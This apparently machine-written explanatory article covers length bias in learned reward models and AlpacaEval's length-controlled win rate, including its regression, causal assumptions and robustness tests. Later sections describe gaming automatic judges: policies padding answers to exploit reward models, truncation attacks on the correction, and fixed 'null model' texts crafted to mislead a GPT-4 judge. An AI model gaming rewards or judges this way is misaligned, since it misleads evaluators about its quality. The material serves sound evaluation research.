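# Separating response length from quality in reward models and automatic evaluation

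## How length enters a learned reward, and what it means to separate it from quality

Developers who turn a language model into an assistant usually train it, at a late stage, to give answers that people like. Asking people to judge every answer would cost too much, so developers first train a second model to predict human judgments and use its scores instead. These scores tend to rise with the length of the answer. Part of the rise is justified, because a longer answer may explain more. The rest, called length bias, rewards length regardless of what the extra words contribute. Training on biased scores makes an assistant wordy, and a leaderboard built on them favours wordy assistants. Methods for separating length from quality try to remove only the unjustified part of the rise.

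### From preferences to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt x with two answers, one that an annotator chose (y⁺) and one that the annotator rejected (y⁻). The annotator may be a person, another language model, or a stand-in such as votes on a forum. A reward model R takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which turns two scores into a probability:

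P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp R(x, y₁) / (exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)) over all pairs, which pushes the score of each chosen answer above that of the rejected one.

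A preference label records which answer the annotator chose, but not why. If annotators chose the longer answer more often than not, the reward model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores, whether the annotators cared about length itself or something correlated with it.

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the policy, π) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. The algorithm in most of the early work is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. The objective is to maximise

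E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is a penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the reference policy, the model from which training started, and β sets how strongly the penalty applies. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the known solution, in which the best policy assigns each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β). Because of the exponential, small flaws in the reward can change the policy a lot. With β = 0.1, if one answer scores 0.2 points higher than another merely for being longer, the ratio of its probability to the other's becomes about 7.4 times what it was under the reference policy.

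Best-of-N samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, without further training the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those under the reference policy.

Evaluation relies on a similar device. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark in which the model under test and a fixed baseline model both answer 805 instructions. An automatic judge, itself a language model, compares the two answers to each instruction and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better. In 2024 the judge was built on GPT-4 Turbo, which also supplied the baseline answers. The win rate is the average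 of these probabilities, so a model compared with itself scores 50%. AlpacaEval's builders at first left length uncontrolled because the human annotators in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference for length much further than they could probably have exploited a human's.

### The diagnosis of 2023

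Researchers had noticed since at least 2020 that answers get longer under this kind of training, and had mostly attributed it to a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the measured improvement came from length. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which are small and old by present standards, and three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to open questions), Stack (technical questions from Stack Exchange) and RLCD (dialogues).

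In their first analysis, they group answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide, where a token is a word or part of one. They calculate the change in mean reward from before to after PPO within each bucket, then average these changes, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket. This average is the gain in reward at roughly constant length. Dividing it by the total gain gives the share that length does not account for. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 points, and only 2% of that gain occurred within buckets.

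| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | human annotators | forum upvotes | generated by prompting |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Mean length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
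| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% figure is fragile because the WebGPT and Stack answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, leaving few buckets that contain both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the policy closer to its starting lengths. The share of the gain not explained by length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers started near the length limit and had little room to grow.

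The other experiment threw the learned reward away. In its place went a formula that looks at nothing but length:

R*(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

The reward peaks when the answer has L tokens and falls off on either side. The target L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared the length-only policy's answers with those of the starting model. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of the comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on human preferences. On the other two datasets, its win rate was one percentage point higher than that policy's.

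The last row of the table is evidence, on two datasets, that the simulated annotators don't simply prefer long answers. On WebGPT, taking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave answers of 141 tokens that won 48% of the time, while the length-only policy won 56% with answers of 118 tokens. RLCD shows the same pattern, but on Stack the two are too close to tell. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training also lowered the win rate on WebGPT and RLCD, even though the answers got longer. Singhal and colleagues conjecture that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. If they are right, the experiment counts heavily against the learned reward, which did hardly better than a reward for length alone, but it does not show that the added length was worthless.

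The preference data favored longer answers only mildly, as the table shows, but the reward models' scores depended heavily on length. Over eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the margin R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) of every training pair over several passes through the data. Most margins stayed near zero, which means the reward model learned little from those pairs. Among pairs with large margins, the chosen answer was usually the longer one when the margin was positive and the shorter one when it was negative, meaning the model scored the rejected answer much higher. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern to learn in data from which the model otherwise learned little. On held-out WebGPT pairs, it picked the right answer 61.5% of the time, where chance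 is 50%.

PPO itself did not cause the lengthening. DPO also lengthened answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, while PPO did not when it used a harmlessness reward model, whose scores correlated negatively with length. None of the remedies the team tried, in the data or in the training, worked on all three datasets.

Reward models have changed since 2023. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five models, four of them at or near the top of a current leaderboard. With 64 answers per prompt, the correlation between reward and length within a prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value. The gap from the 2023 result is large, although the comparison is rough because the prompts differ. Several of the newer models err in the opposite direction and penalize long answers.

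### Why length cannot simply be deleted

The bucket analysis attributes to length everything that changes along with it. If an answer grows from 100 to 200 tokens because it now includes a step that was missing, it moves to another bucket, and the analysis counts the reward for that step as a reward for length. The 98% on WebGPT is therefore an upper estimate of how much padding contributed, and the true figure may be much lower.

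Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate length from quality in an automatic judge. They model the quality a judge perceives as the sum of desirability (correctness, consistency, absence of toxicity), which does not depend on length, and the amount of information, which usually grows with length. With GPT-4 as the judge, answers written to a request for detail beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But when the researchers pasted the same answer three times, adding length but no information, it lost to the original more often than it won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost, so this judge, at least, was not simply rewarding length. Pasting an answer three times is crude padding, though, and a judge that penalizes it may still reward a fluent paragraph that restates the previous one.

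How much length matters also depends on the question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast requests for a thorough explanation with questions that need only a direct reply, such as what gives garlic its spice. They trained reward models on WebGPT with two existing remedies for length bias, balanced preference data and a separate length component. Both lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.51 to about −0.1. The error rate fell from 64% to 37–39% on pairs they class as length-neutral, but rose from 19% to 44–45% on length-sensitive pairs. Part of this trade-off comes from how the researchers sorted the pairs, because they used the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers and did not read the questions. Overall accuracy, which does not depend on the sorting, also fell, from 62% to 59% with balancing and to 58% with the separate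 component.

### Three meanings of separation

Papers on "disentangling" length from quality pursue at least three different goals, and a method can reach one of them and miss the others.

The easiest meaning of separation to check is zero correlation between reward and length over some dataset. This can guarantee little. In an invented example, a reward model gives one point for each correct fact in an answer and one more point for every 100 words.

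| Answer | Words | Correct facts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 300 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 300 | 0 | 3 |

The short and long answers both average 4 points, so the correlation between length and reward is zero. A correction that estimates the slope of reward on length from these four answers therefore leaves the rewards unchanged. Yet B and C contain the same number of facts, and C scores two points more for its extra 200 words. The long answers in this dataset happen to have worse content, which offsets the length bonus in the averages. A policy trained on this reward will soon learn to exploit that bonus.

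The correlation also depends on which answers are included. A correlation pooled across prompts partly reflects that some prompts call for longer answers than others. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one. Lamparth and colleagues add that subtracting a feature's fitted share of the score removes an association in the dataset at hand, but not the feature's causal contribution.

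A stricter goal is that two answers with the same content get the same reward, whatever their length. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, test for this by rewriting an answer to a different length while preserving its meaning, then checking whether the reward model's ranking flips. By their rule, a win for the longer answer shows length bias only if its content is no better. Fein and colleagues hold correctness fixed instead. They pair a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem with a correct one of similar length (about 170 words), then with a wordier version of the correct one (about 480 words). An unbiased reward model should pick the correct solution equally often in both cases. An older model chose at chance level when the correct solution was short and did far better when it was wordy, while several newer models did worse with the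 wordy version. For one of these overcorrected models, Skywork-Llama-8B, reward and length still have a correlation of 0.27 on a general benchmark. A real reward model can therefore be biased against longer answers even when its rewards correlate positively with length.

Correlations can also overstate the effect of length on reward. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) compare two estimates of this effect in *RATE*. The naive estimate subtracts the average reward of short answers from that of long ones. The causal estimate uses a language model to rewrite answers, and aims to measure how an answer's reward would change if only its length changed. Because the rewriter also fixes typos and smooths the style, the method rewrites each answer twice, once to the other length and once back, and compares the two rewrites so that these side effects roughly cancel. For leading reward models of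 the time, the naive estimates were much larger than the causal ones, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. This interpretation depends on the quality of the rewrites, and there is no ground truth for a perfect rewrite.

The remaining goal concerns the preference at equal length. Dubois and colleagues ask what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's, and estimate it with a regression in which they set the length difference to zero. This differs from asking whether a judge is indifferent to length when content is equal. Suppose a judge counts only correct facts, a model always gives four in 300 words, and a baseline gives two in 100. The judge has no length bias, and the model wins every time. But the model's 300-word answers don't show whether, held to 100 words, it would keep all four facts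 by writing tersely or drop two and only tie with the baseline.

Separating length from quality requires what causal inference calls positivity, which means that the data must contain some cases of each condition being compared. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this problem for AlpacaEval, which does not check for positivity. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, nobody can accurately estimate how good they would be at the baseline's length. The paper questions one of its own results for this reason, a length-controlled win rate that seemed too high compared with the same model's score on another benchmark. It suggests prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers as a possible remedy, since this would supply the missing cases.

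## The regression behind length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues designed the regression behind AlpacaEval's length-controlled (LC) win rate. It is applied to the judge's finished verdicts and doesn't change the judge, which suits a benchmark whose judge is a closed commercial model that users cannot retrain. The method therefore depends on whether a short formula can separate the effect of length on the verdicts from the effect of the model being evaluated.

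### The verdicts and the formula

For each of the 805 instructions x, let z_m be the answer of the evaluated model m and z_b that of the baseline b. According to the AlpacaEval documentation, the judge sees the two answers in random order and replies with a single token. From the probabilities the judge gave to the possible replies, the software computes f(z_m, z_b, x), the probability that the judge prefers z_m. If the two answers are identical, each gets half. In this notation, the raw win rate is

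winrate(m, b) = 100 · E_x[f(z_m, z_b, x)]

Besides giving a model 50 against itself, this score always lies between 0 and 100, and swapping the two models turns a 70 into a 30. Dubois and colleagues wanted a corrected score with the same properties, which rules out most simple fixes, such as dividing the win rate by length. They model the verdict as

q(m wins) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_{m,b} · tanh[(len(z_m) − len(z_b)) / s] + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

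where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model and s is the standard deviation of the length difference. The three terms add up to log-odds, so a total of zero means an even chance and a positive total favors m.

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is model m's advantage over the baseline regardless of the instruction or the response lengths. In the length term, φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this pair of models are associated with the difference in length. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than at others. In this term, γ_x is how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and ψ_m is how much model m benefits from that difficulty.

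### Why the length difference goes through tanh

Dividing by s puts length differences on a common scale, so φ means the same thing for a pair of terse models as for a pair of wordy ones. Standardization usually subtracts the average difference first, but this formula does not. If it did, zero would mean the model's usual excess length instead of equal length, and setting the term to zero would not correct for length.

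The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out towards 1 and −1. Dubois and colleagues use it because they expect extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. The first extra paragraph may impress a judge, but the tenth will hardly add anything. Suppose, for illustration, that φ is 0.8 and the other two terms are zero.

| Extra length, in standard deviations | Length term | Predicted chance of winning | Same, without tanh |
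|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 59% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 65% | 69% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 68% | 83% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 69% | 92% |

Without tanh, a few extremely long answers would have enormous predicted effects, and the fit would have to bend φ to accommodate them.

LMSYS (2024), the organization behind Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, instead divides the length difference by the sum of the two lengths. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens then count as nearly equal in length, but answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. AlpacaEval's formula gives both pairs the same value because each differs by 20 tokens.

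### Setting length to zero

The LC win rate drops the length term and averages what remains over the instructions:

winrate_LC(m, b) = 100 · E_x[ σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ) ]

If the model's answers in the invented example were one standard deviation longer than the baseline's on all 805 instructions, its raw win rate would be about 65%, since σ(0.8 × 0.76) = σ(0.61) ≈ 0.65. Without the length term, the log-odds are zero and the LC win rate is 50%, so the whole lead came from length. A model with the same coefficient whose answers were one standard deviation shorter would have a raw win rate of 35%, which the correction would also bring to 50%. If the model with longer answers were also somewhat weaker than the baseline, with θ_m − θ_b = −0.5, its raw win rate would still be 53%, but its LC win rate would be only 38%.

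The logistic function turns log-odds into probabilities before they are averaged, and this order affects the result. If a model has log-odds of 0 on half the instructions and 3 on the other half, its win probabilities are 50% and 95%, which average to about 73%. Averaging the log-odds first would give 82%, which is not the average win probability.

The formula keeps the properties of the raw win rate because every term in it is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the models only flips its sign. This is clear for the differences θ_m − θ_b and ψ_m − ψ_b. It also holds for the length term, as long as φ is the same for the pair in either order, because swapping the models reverses the length difference and tanh(−u) = −tanh(u). Since σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u), the two models' scores against each other add up to 100%. When a model is compared with itself, all three terms are zero and the score is 50%.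 Adding other antisymmetric terms preserves these properties, so the same design can control for lists or other features of style.

Dubois and colleagues can also predict the LC win rate between any two models on the leaderboard from comparisons with one baseline, even if the judge never compared the two. This works because φ, the coefficient that belongs to a particular pair of models, drops out of the LC formula, while θ and ψ belong to single models. A model with θ = 1.0 should beat one with θ = 0.4 about 65% of the time if their ψ values are equal. The prediction assumes that strengths add up consistently on each instruction, so the formula cannot represent a case where model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A on the same instruction.

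### Fitting the coefficients

The fit minimizes cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities. For a single verdict, the loss is −[f log q + (1 − f) log(1 − q)], which is smallest when the predicted probability q equals the judge's probability f.

With a single baseline, θ_b and ψ_b can be folded into the coefficients of the other models. That leaves three numbers per model (θ, φ and ψ) and one per instruction (γ). For 128 models and 805 instructions, there are 1,189 unknowns and 103,040 verdicts. The verdicts are plentiful, but fitting everything at once would be awkward for a public leaderboard, because each new model would shift the scores of all the old ones.

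Dubois and colleagues avoid this by fitting in two stages. They first run a joint regression over all models with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at one, and keep only the instruction difficulties γ_x. A high γ_x means that models in general do better than usual against the baseline on instruction x, after allowing for the lengths of their responses. They then hold these difficulties fixed and estimate θ, φ and ψ for each model from that model's own 805 verdicts. Adding a model therefore requires fitting only its own three coefficients and leaves published scores unchanged. Refitting γ_x each time would make the difficulties slightly more accurate, but Dubois and colleagues did not think this was worth a constantly changing leaderboard.

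Both stages use L2 regularization and five-fold cross-validation to limit overfitting. L2 regularization adds a penalty proportional to the squares of the coefficients, which keeps them small unless larger values fit the data clearly better. Five-fold cross-validation splits the verdicts into five parts, fits on four and checks the predictions on the fifth, repeating until each part has been held out once. A weak extra penalty on φ alone pushes the fit to attribute a model's results to the model term first and only the remainder to length. This guards against developers who deliberately truncate their bad answers.

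### The causal reading

A regression coefficient describes an association. Interpreting the LC win rate as the win rate if the lengths had been equal requires a causal argument, which Dubois and colleagues borrow from mediation analysis. A mediator is a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the classic example of a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes clots. The pill's total effect on clotting combines both paths, while its direct effect is the effect with pregnancy held fixed.

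In AlpacaEval, the choice of model takes the place of the pill, the length difference takes the place of pregnancy, and the judge's preference takes the place of the clots. Some of a model's influence on the verdict runs through the length of its answers, and the rest does not. Write Y_{m,d} for the judge's preference if model m wrote the answer and something set the length difference to d. The controlled direct effect is then

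CDE(d) = E[Y_{m,d} − Y_{b,d}]

AlpacaEval sets d to zero. With equal lengths, the baseline scores 50% against itself, so the effect is the LC win rate minus 50 percentage points.

Pearl contrasts this with the natural direct effect, which fixes the mediator at the level each case would have had without the treatment. For AlpacaEval the two effects are equal, because the baseline's length difference from itself is always zero. The comparison therefore sets each answer's length to the one the baseline used for that instruction, rather than to a single length for all answers.

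The result holds at that length and may not hold at others. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that a controlled direct effect takes different values at different levels of the mediator when the cause and the mediator interact. A model that elaborates well but summarizes badly might beat GPT-4 Turbo at 300 words and lose to it at 50. Dubois and colleagues list the choice of equal lengths as a simplifying assumption. The regression also assumes that φ does not vary with the instruction, so an extra standard deviation of length changes the log-odds by the same amount on a request for a thorough explanation as on a question with a one-line answer.

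### What has to be true for it to work

An experiment could estimate the controlled direct effect by randomly assigning both the model and the length, but AlpacaEval controls only the model. Without random assignment, the estimate depends on assumptions about confounders, which are variables that influence two others and so create an association between them. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, describes two kinds of confounding that must be absent or adjusted for to estimate a controlled direct effect.

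Confounding between the cause (the model) and the outcome (which response is preferred) would arise if, say, strong models answered easy instructions and weak models answered hard ones. AlpacaEval prevents this by having every model answer the same 805 instructions.

The other lies between the mediator and the outcome, and here the benchmark has no such protection. *BayesGmed*, which describes software for mediation analysis, states the condition as Y(a, m) ⊥ M | A, Z, where A is the cause, M is the mediator and Z is the set of background variables that the analysis adjusts for. For AlpacaEval this means that, among one model's answers to instructions of similar difficulty, an answer's actual length must be independent of how the judge would rate it at a given length. This is a strong assumption. Each model gives one answer per instruction, so the data never include a short and a long version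 of the same answer. The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing answers to different instructions, and those differ in much besides length.

The instruction term, γ_x, helps with part of this. If a type of question leads all models to write more and also to do better against the baseline, γ_x can absorb that correlation. Dubois and colleagues include the term mainly to make the estimates more precise, and it cannot absorb effects specific to one model's answer to one question.

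The formula also shows what goes wrong without positivity, the requirement that each model produce some answers near the baseline's length. Suppose a model's answers are on average four standard deviations longer than the baseline's. Almost every value of tanh is then close to 1, so the length term adds nearly the same constant, φ, to every comparison. The data determine the sum of θ and φ but provide almost no information about how to divide it. The division therefore depends on the penalties, and because φ has an extra one, much of the length bonus may stay in θ and survive the correction. This could explain the suspiciously high LC win rate in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, where training had lengthened the model's answers by 1,883 characters on average. The paper did not check how the fit divided the sum, so this is a guess.

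### When content causes both the length and the preference

More data would not remove the confounding. Suppose a judge counts correct facts and ignores length. On half the instructions, a model includes facts that the baseline lacks. Those answers are longer, and the judge prefers them 88% of the time. On the other half, the two models' answers match in content and length, and the judge picks each model half the time. The model's raw win rate is therefore 69%.

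If we ignore the penalties and the instruction term, the regression can reproduce these verdicts exactly with θ_m − θ_b = 0 and a length term worth 2 points of log-odds on the longer answers. Setting that term to zero gives an LC win rate of 50%. The correction removed the model's entire lead even though the judge had no length bias, because the formula has no term for the extra facts and their effect was attributed to length. Whether 50% or 69% is right depends, again, on whether a shorter answer would still include the facts.

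Confounding can also inflate a score. Suppose a model refuses half the instructions in a single line and wins 5% of those comparisons, but matches the baseline in quality and length on the rest. Its raw win rate is 27.5%, but the regression attributes the losses to brevity and gives an LC win rate of 50%. Deliberate truncation exploits the same weakness. The extra penalty on φ limits the inflation but doesn't remove the confounding.

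In principle, one could fix this by measuring content and adding it to the regression. Given a count of the facts in each answer, and enough answers in which that count did not track length, the regression could estimate the effect of each separately. But the benchmark has no reliable automatic measure of content, which is why it uses a judge. Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that the problem is real, since GPT-4 favored detailed answers but not merely repetitive ones. To the extent that AlpacaEval's judge behaves similarly, φ measures information as well as verbosity, and setting the length term to zero removes the effect of both.

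The LC win rate also removes a preference that people share. According to the AlpacaEval documentation, when two answers differed in length by more than 30 characters, crowd workers chose the longer one 64% of the time and the benchmark's original GPT-4 judge chose it 68% of the time. A correction meant to match the crowd workers would remove only the judge's small excess. The LC win rate removes the whole association between length and preference, which makes sense if the workers' own preference was a bias, as the documentation suggests it may be, but goes too far if they preferred the longer answers for their content.

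### Why the formula cannot serve as a reward

The LC formula can correct a judge, but it can't serve as a training reward, because a reward has to distinguish between different answers to the same prompt. Once the length term is removed, the formula depends only on the model and the instruction. If the same policy gives a brilliant answer and a useless one to the same prompt, both get the same score, so best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning would have no basis for favoring the better one.

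The coefficients would also be hard to obtain during training. Every policy update would require new values of θ, φ and ψ, estimated from new judged comparisons. The difficulties γ_x exist only for the 805 benchmark instructions, while training uses other prompts.

Simply leaving out the identities would spoil the estimate of length. If the better models on a leaderboard also write longer answers, a regression of verdicts on length alone credits length with their skill. The model term prevents this by comparing each model's longer answers with its own shorter ones. Adaptations of the method keep the identities for this reason, or at least in this role. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025), which compares ways of making language models write to a requested length, adjusts its judge's scores with a plain linear regression:

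score = β₀ + β_M · Method + β_m · Model + β_l · Length + error

Method and Model are categorical variables that record which technique and which language model produced each text. The regression has no baseline, no tanh and only one length coefficient, but it still has to account for the source of each text.

A version suitable for training would keep the judge's verdict on each answer and subtract only the length term from its log-odds. With φ = 0.8, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's would fall from a 65% win probability to 50%, and an equally long answer with a 90% win probability would fall to 83%. The two answers would still get different scores, as a reward requires. But φ would still be estimated from an earlier model's answers, and it may not fit those of a policy that has since learned to exploit the corrected score. Dubois and colleagues suggest trying their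 correction in reinforcement learning but leave that to others. Later corrections for reward models adjust the reward scores directly.

Developers often use the LC win rate only to evaluate the finished model. In *RAINBOW PO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) sampled five answers to each training prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ranked them with a separate reward model, ArmoRM, and trained on the best and worst of each five. They reported LC win rates for the resulting models, but any length bias in ArmoRM's rankings had already shaped the training pairs.

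## How well length-controlled win rates hold up

AlpacaEval's data can show how the LC win rate behaves, but they cannot confirm the causal assumptions behind it. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues measured how far a model's score moves when a prompt asks for longer or shorter answers, how closely the score's ranking of models matches human votes, and how much a developer could gain by tampering with the answers.

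### Asking for longer or shorter answers

Dubois and colleagues call a metric gameable if just prompting a model to be concise or verbose changes the model's score a lot. They had six models answer the instructions in three ways: as usual, when asked for as much detail as possible, and when asked to be as concise as possible without leaving out anything necessary.

| Win rate (%) | Concise: raw | Concise: LC | Standard: raw | Standard: LC | Verbose: raw | Verbose: LC |
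|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The baseline's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the prompt, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Over the whole test, length control reduced the normalized standard deviation of the three scores (their spread relative to their size) from about 25% to 10%.

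For the weaker models, much of that improvement comes from measuring the spread in relative terms. In percentage points, Claude 2.1's range narrowed only from 15.2 to 12.1, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's widened from 5.4 to 6.2. The correction also raises these models' scores, so the same spread in points is smaller relative to the score. A developer could still raise a model's score by prompting it for detail. With the verbose prompt, Claude 2.1 reached an LC win rate of 30.3%, level with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which led it by five points when both answered normally.

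Some of the remaining change in win rate may reflect a real difference in quality, because a model prompted to be brief can leave out facts the reader needs. The test did not measure how much content each prompt added or removed, so we can't infer from it how low gameability should be.

### Agreement with human votes

A score that ignored the answers would have no gameability, so Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models, because win rates and Arena ratings are not linearly related. Over the 38 models on both leaderboards, the correlation was 0.94 with raw win rates and 0.98 with length control. These correspond to typical (root-mean-square) differences in rank of about 3.8 and 2.2 places.

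The improvement is uncertain because the sample has only 38 models. A bootstrap, which redraws the sample at random many times to see how much a result depends on the cases in it, gave a p-value of 0.07. The comparison with MT-Bench, another benchmark with a GPT-4 judge, gave 0.06. Both miss the customary threshold of 0.05. This is good evidence that removing length did not harm the ranking, but weaker evidence that it helped.

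The largest changes in rank under length control fit the idea that some developers had exploited the judge. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places. An open model from Snorkel, built on Mistral and using the best of 16 sampled answers, averaged 2,616 characters and fell eight places. Open models that had gone through preference training generally lost the most places. Dubois and colleagues call this consistent with exploitation, but the evidence doesn't confirm it because nobody examined how those developers had chosen their training targets.

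Chatbot Arena is an imperfect standard for comparison because its March 2024 ranking did not correct for length, and its voters may also have preferred long answers. But if length had influenced the voters as strongly as it influenced the judge, removing its effect from the judge's verdicts should have made the two rankings agree less. They agreed at least as well as before, so on this leaderboard the judge probably rewarded length more than the voters did.

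Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large as the judge did not change the ranking of the five models compared, although it moved their win rates by as much as 12.8 points.

### Tampering with the answers

Dubois and colleagues tested a truncation attack that makes a model's losses look like the result of brevity. The attack cuts almost every answer to a few characters and leaves intact only those that are much better than the baseline's answers and about the same length.

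Truncated GPT-4 answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%. The length-control regression raised this to 25.9% without the extra penalty on φ, the length coefficient, and to 12.2% with it. The penalty made no perceptible difference to the win rates of models whose answers had not been manipulated.

Even 12.2% is more than three times the raw score. But four versions of GPT-4 near the top of the leaderboard had LC win rates between 30.2% and 50% with their answers intact, so this attack would have lowered their scores considerably. It is stronger evidence that the formula can fail than that cheating improves a model's score. A developer who truncated only the answers least likely to win would lose less and might end up with a higher score.

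The same paper compares the regression with two simpler corrections that AlpacaEval's users had proposed.

| | Gameability | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The length-balanced win rate uses stratification. It splits the instructions into those on which the model wrote more than the baseline and those on which it wrote less, then averages the two groups' results so that each counts for half the score. This works if both groups are large. If a model writes more than the baseline on 795 of the 805 instructions, the remaining ten determine half its score, and each of those verdicts can shift the total by five points.

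A developer can exploit this instability by truncating answers. Suppose they keep 20 answers that are longer than the baseline's and win 90% of the time, and cut the other 785 to fragments that win 2% of the time. The raw win rate is about 4%, but the length-balanced win rate is the average of 90% and 2%, or 46%. The measured gain was similar, at 40.8 points from a raw win rate of 3.7%.

For the length-normalized win rate, Dubois and colleagues tried several formulas and kept the best, which divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length. It resists truncation better than the regression does, presumably because it only rescales the raw score, so a score of 3.7% stays low even when doubled. But the result no longer behaves like a win rate. If the divisor is 1.2 for the wordier of two models and 0.8 for the other, a 70–30 lead becomes 58 against 37.5, which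 doesn't add up to 100.

The regression has a fairly large advantage over both rivals in gameability, but its correlation is only 0.02 or 0.03 higher. That is smaller than the 0.04 difference that was not significant, so correlation is a weak reason to prefer the regression.

All three corrections start from the judge's verdicts, so they inherit any errors in them. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, demonstrated this with "null models", programs that return the same fixed text to every instruction. A human reader would never prefer such a text to a real answer. Texts that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons before AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge, but one designed to mislead the judge had a raw win rate of 76.9% and an LC win rate of 86.5%. The best verified model at the time had an LC win rate of 57.5%. Length control raised the misleading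 text's win rate by almost ten points, which they attribute to its shortness. Anyone who read the submission would notice the fraud, but Zheng and colleagues warn that a determined developer could make a subtler one.

### Matching the length of the reference answer

An evaluator can compare a model's answers with references of similar length instead of estimating how the model would do at the baseline's length. Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that does this. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer every AlpacaEval instruction once in each of five length ranges, from at most 200 words up to 800 to 1,000. The judge then compares each answer under test with the reference from the same range. Padding an answer moves it into a higher range, where the judge compares it with a longer reference.

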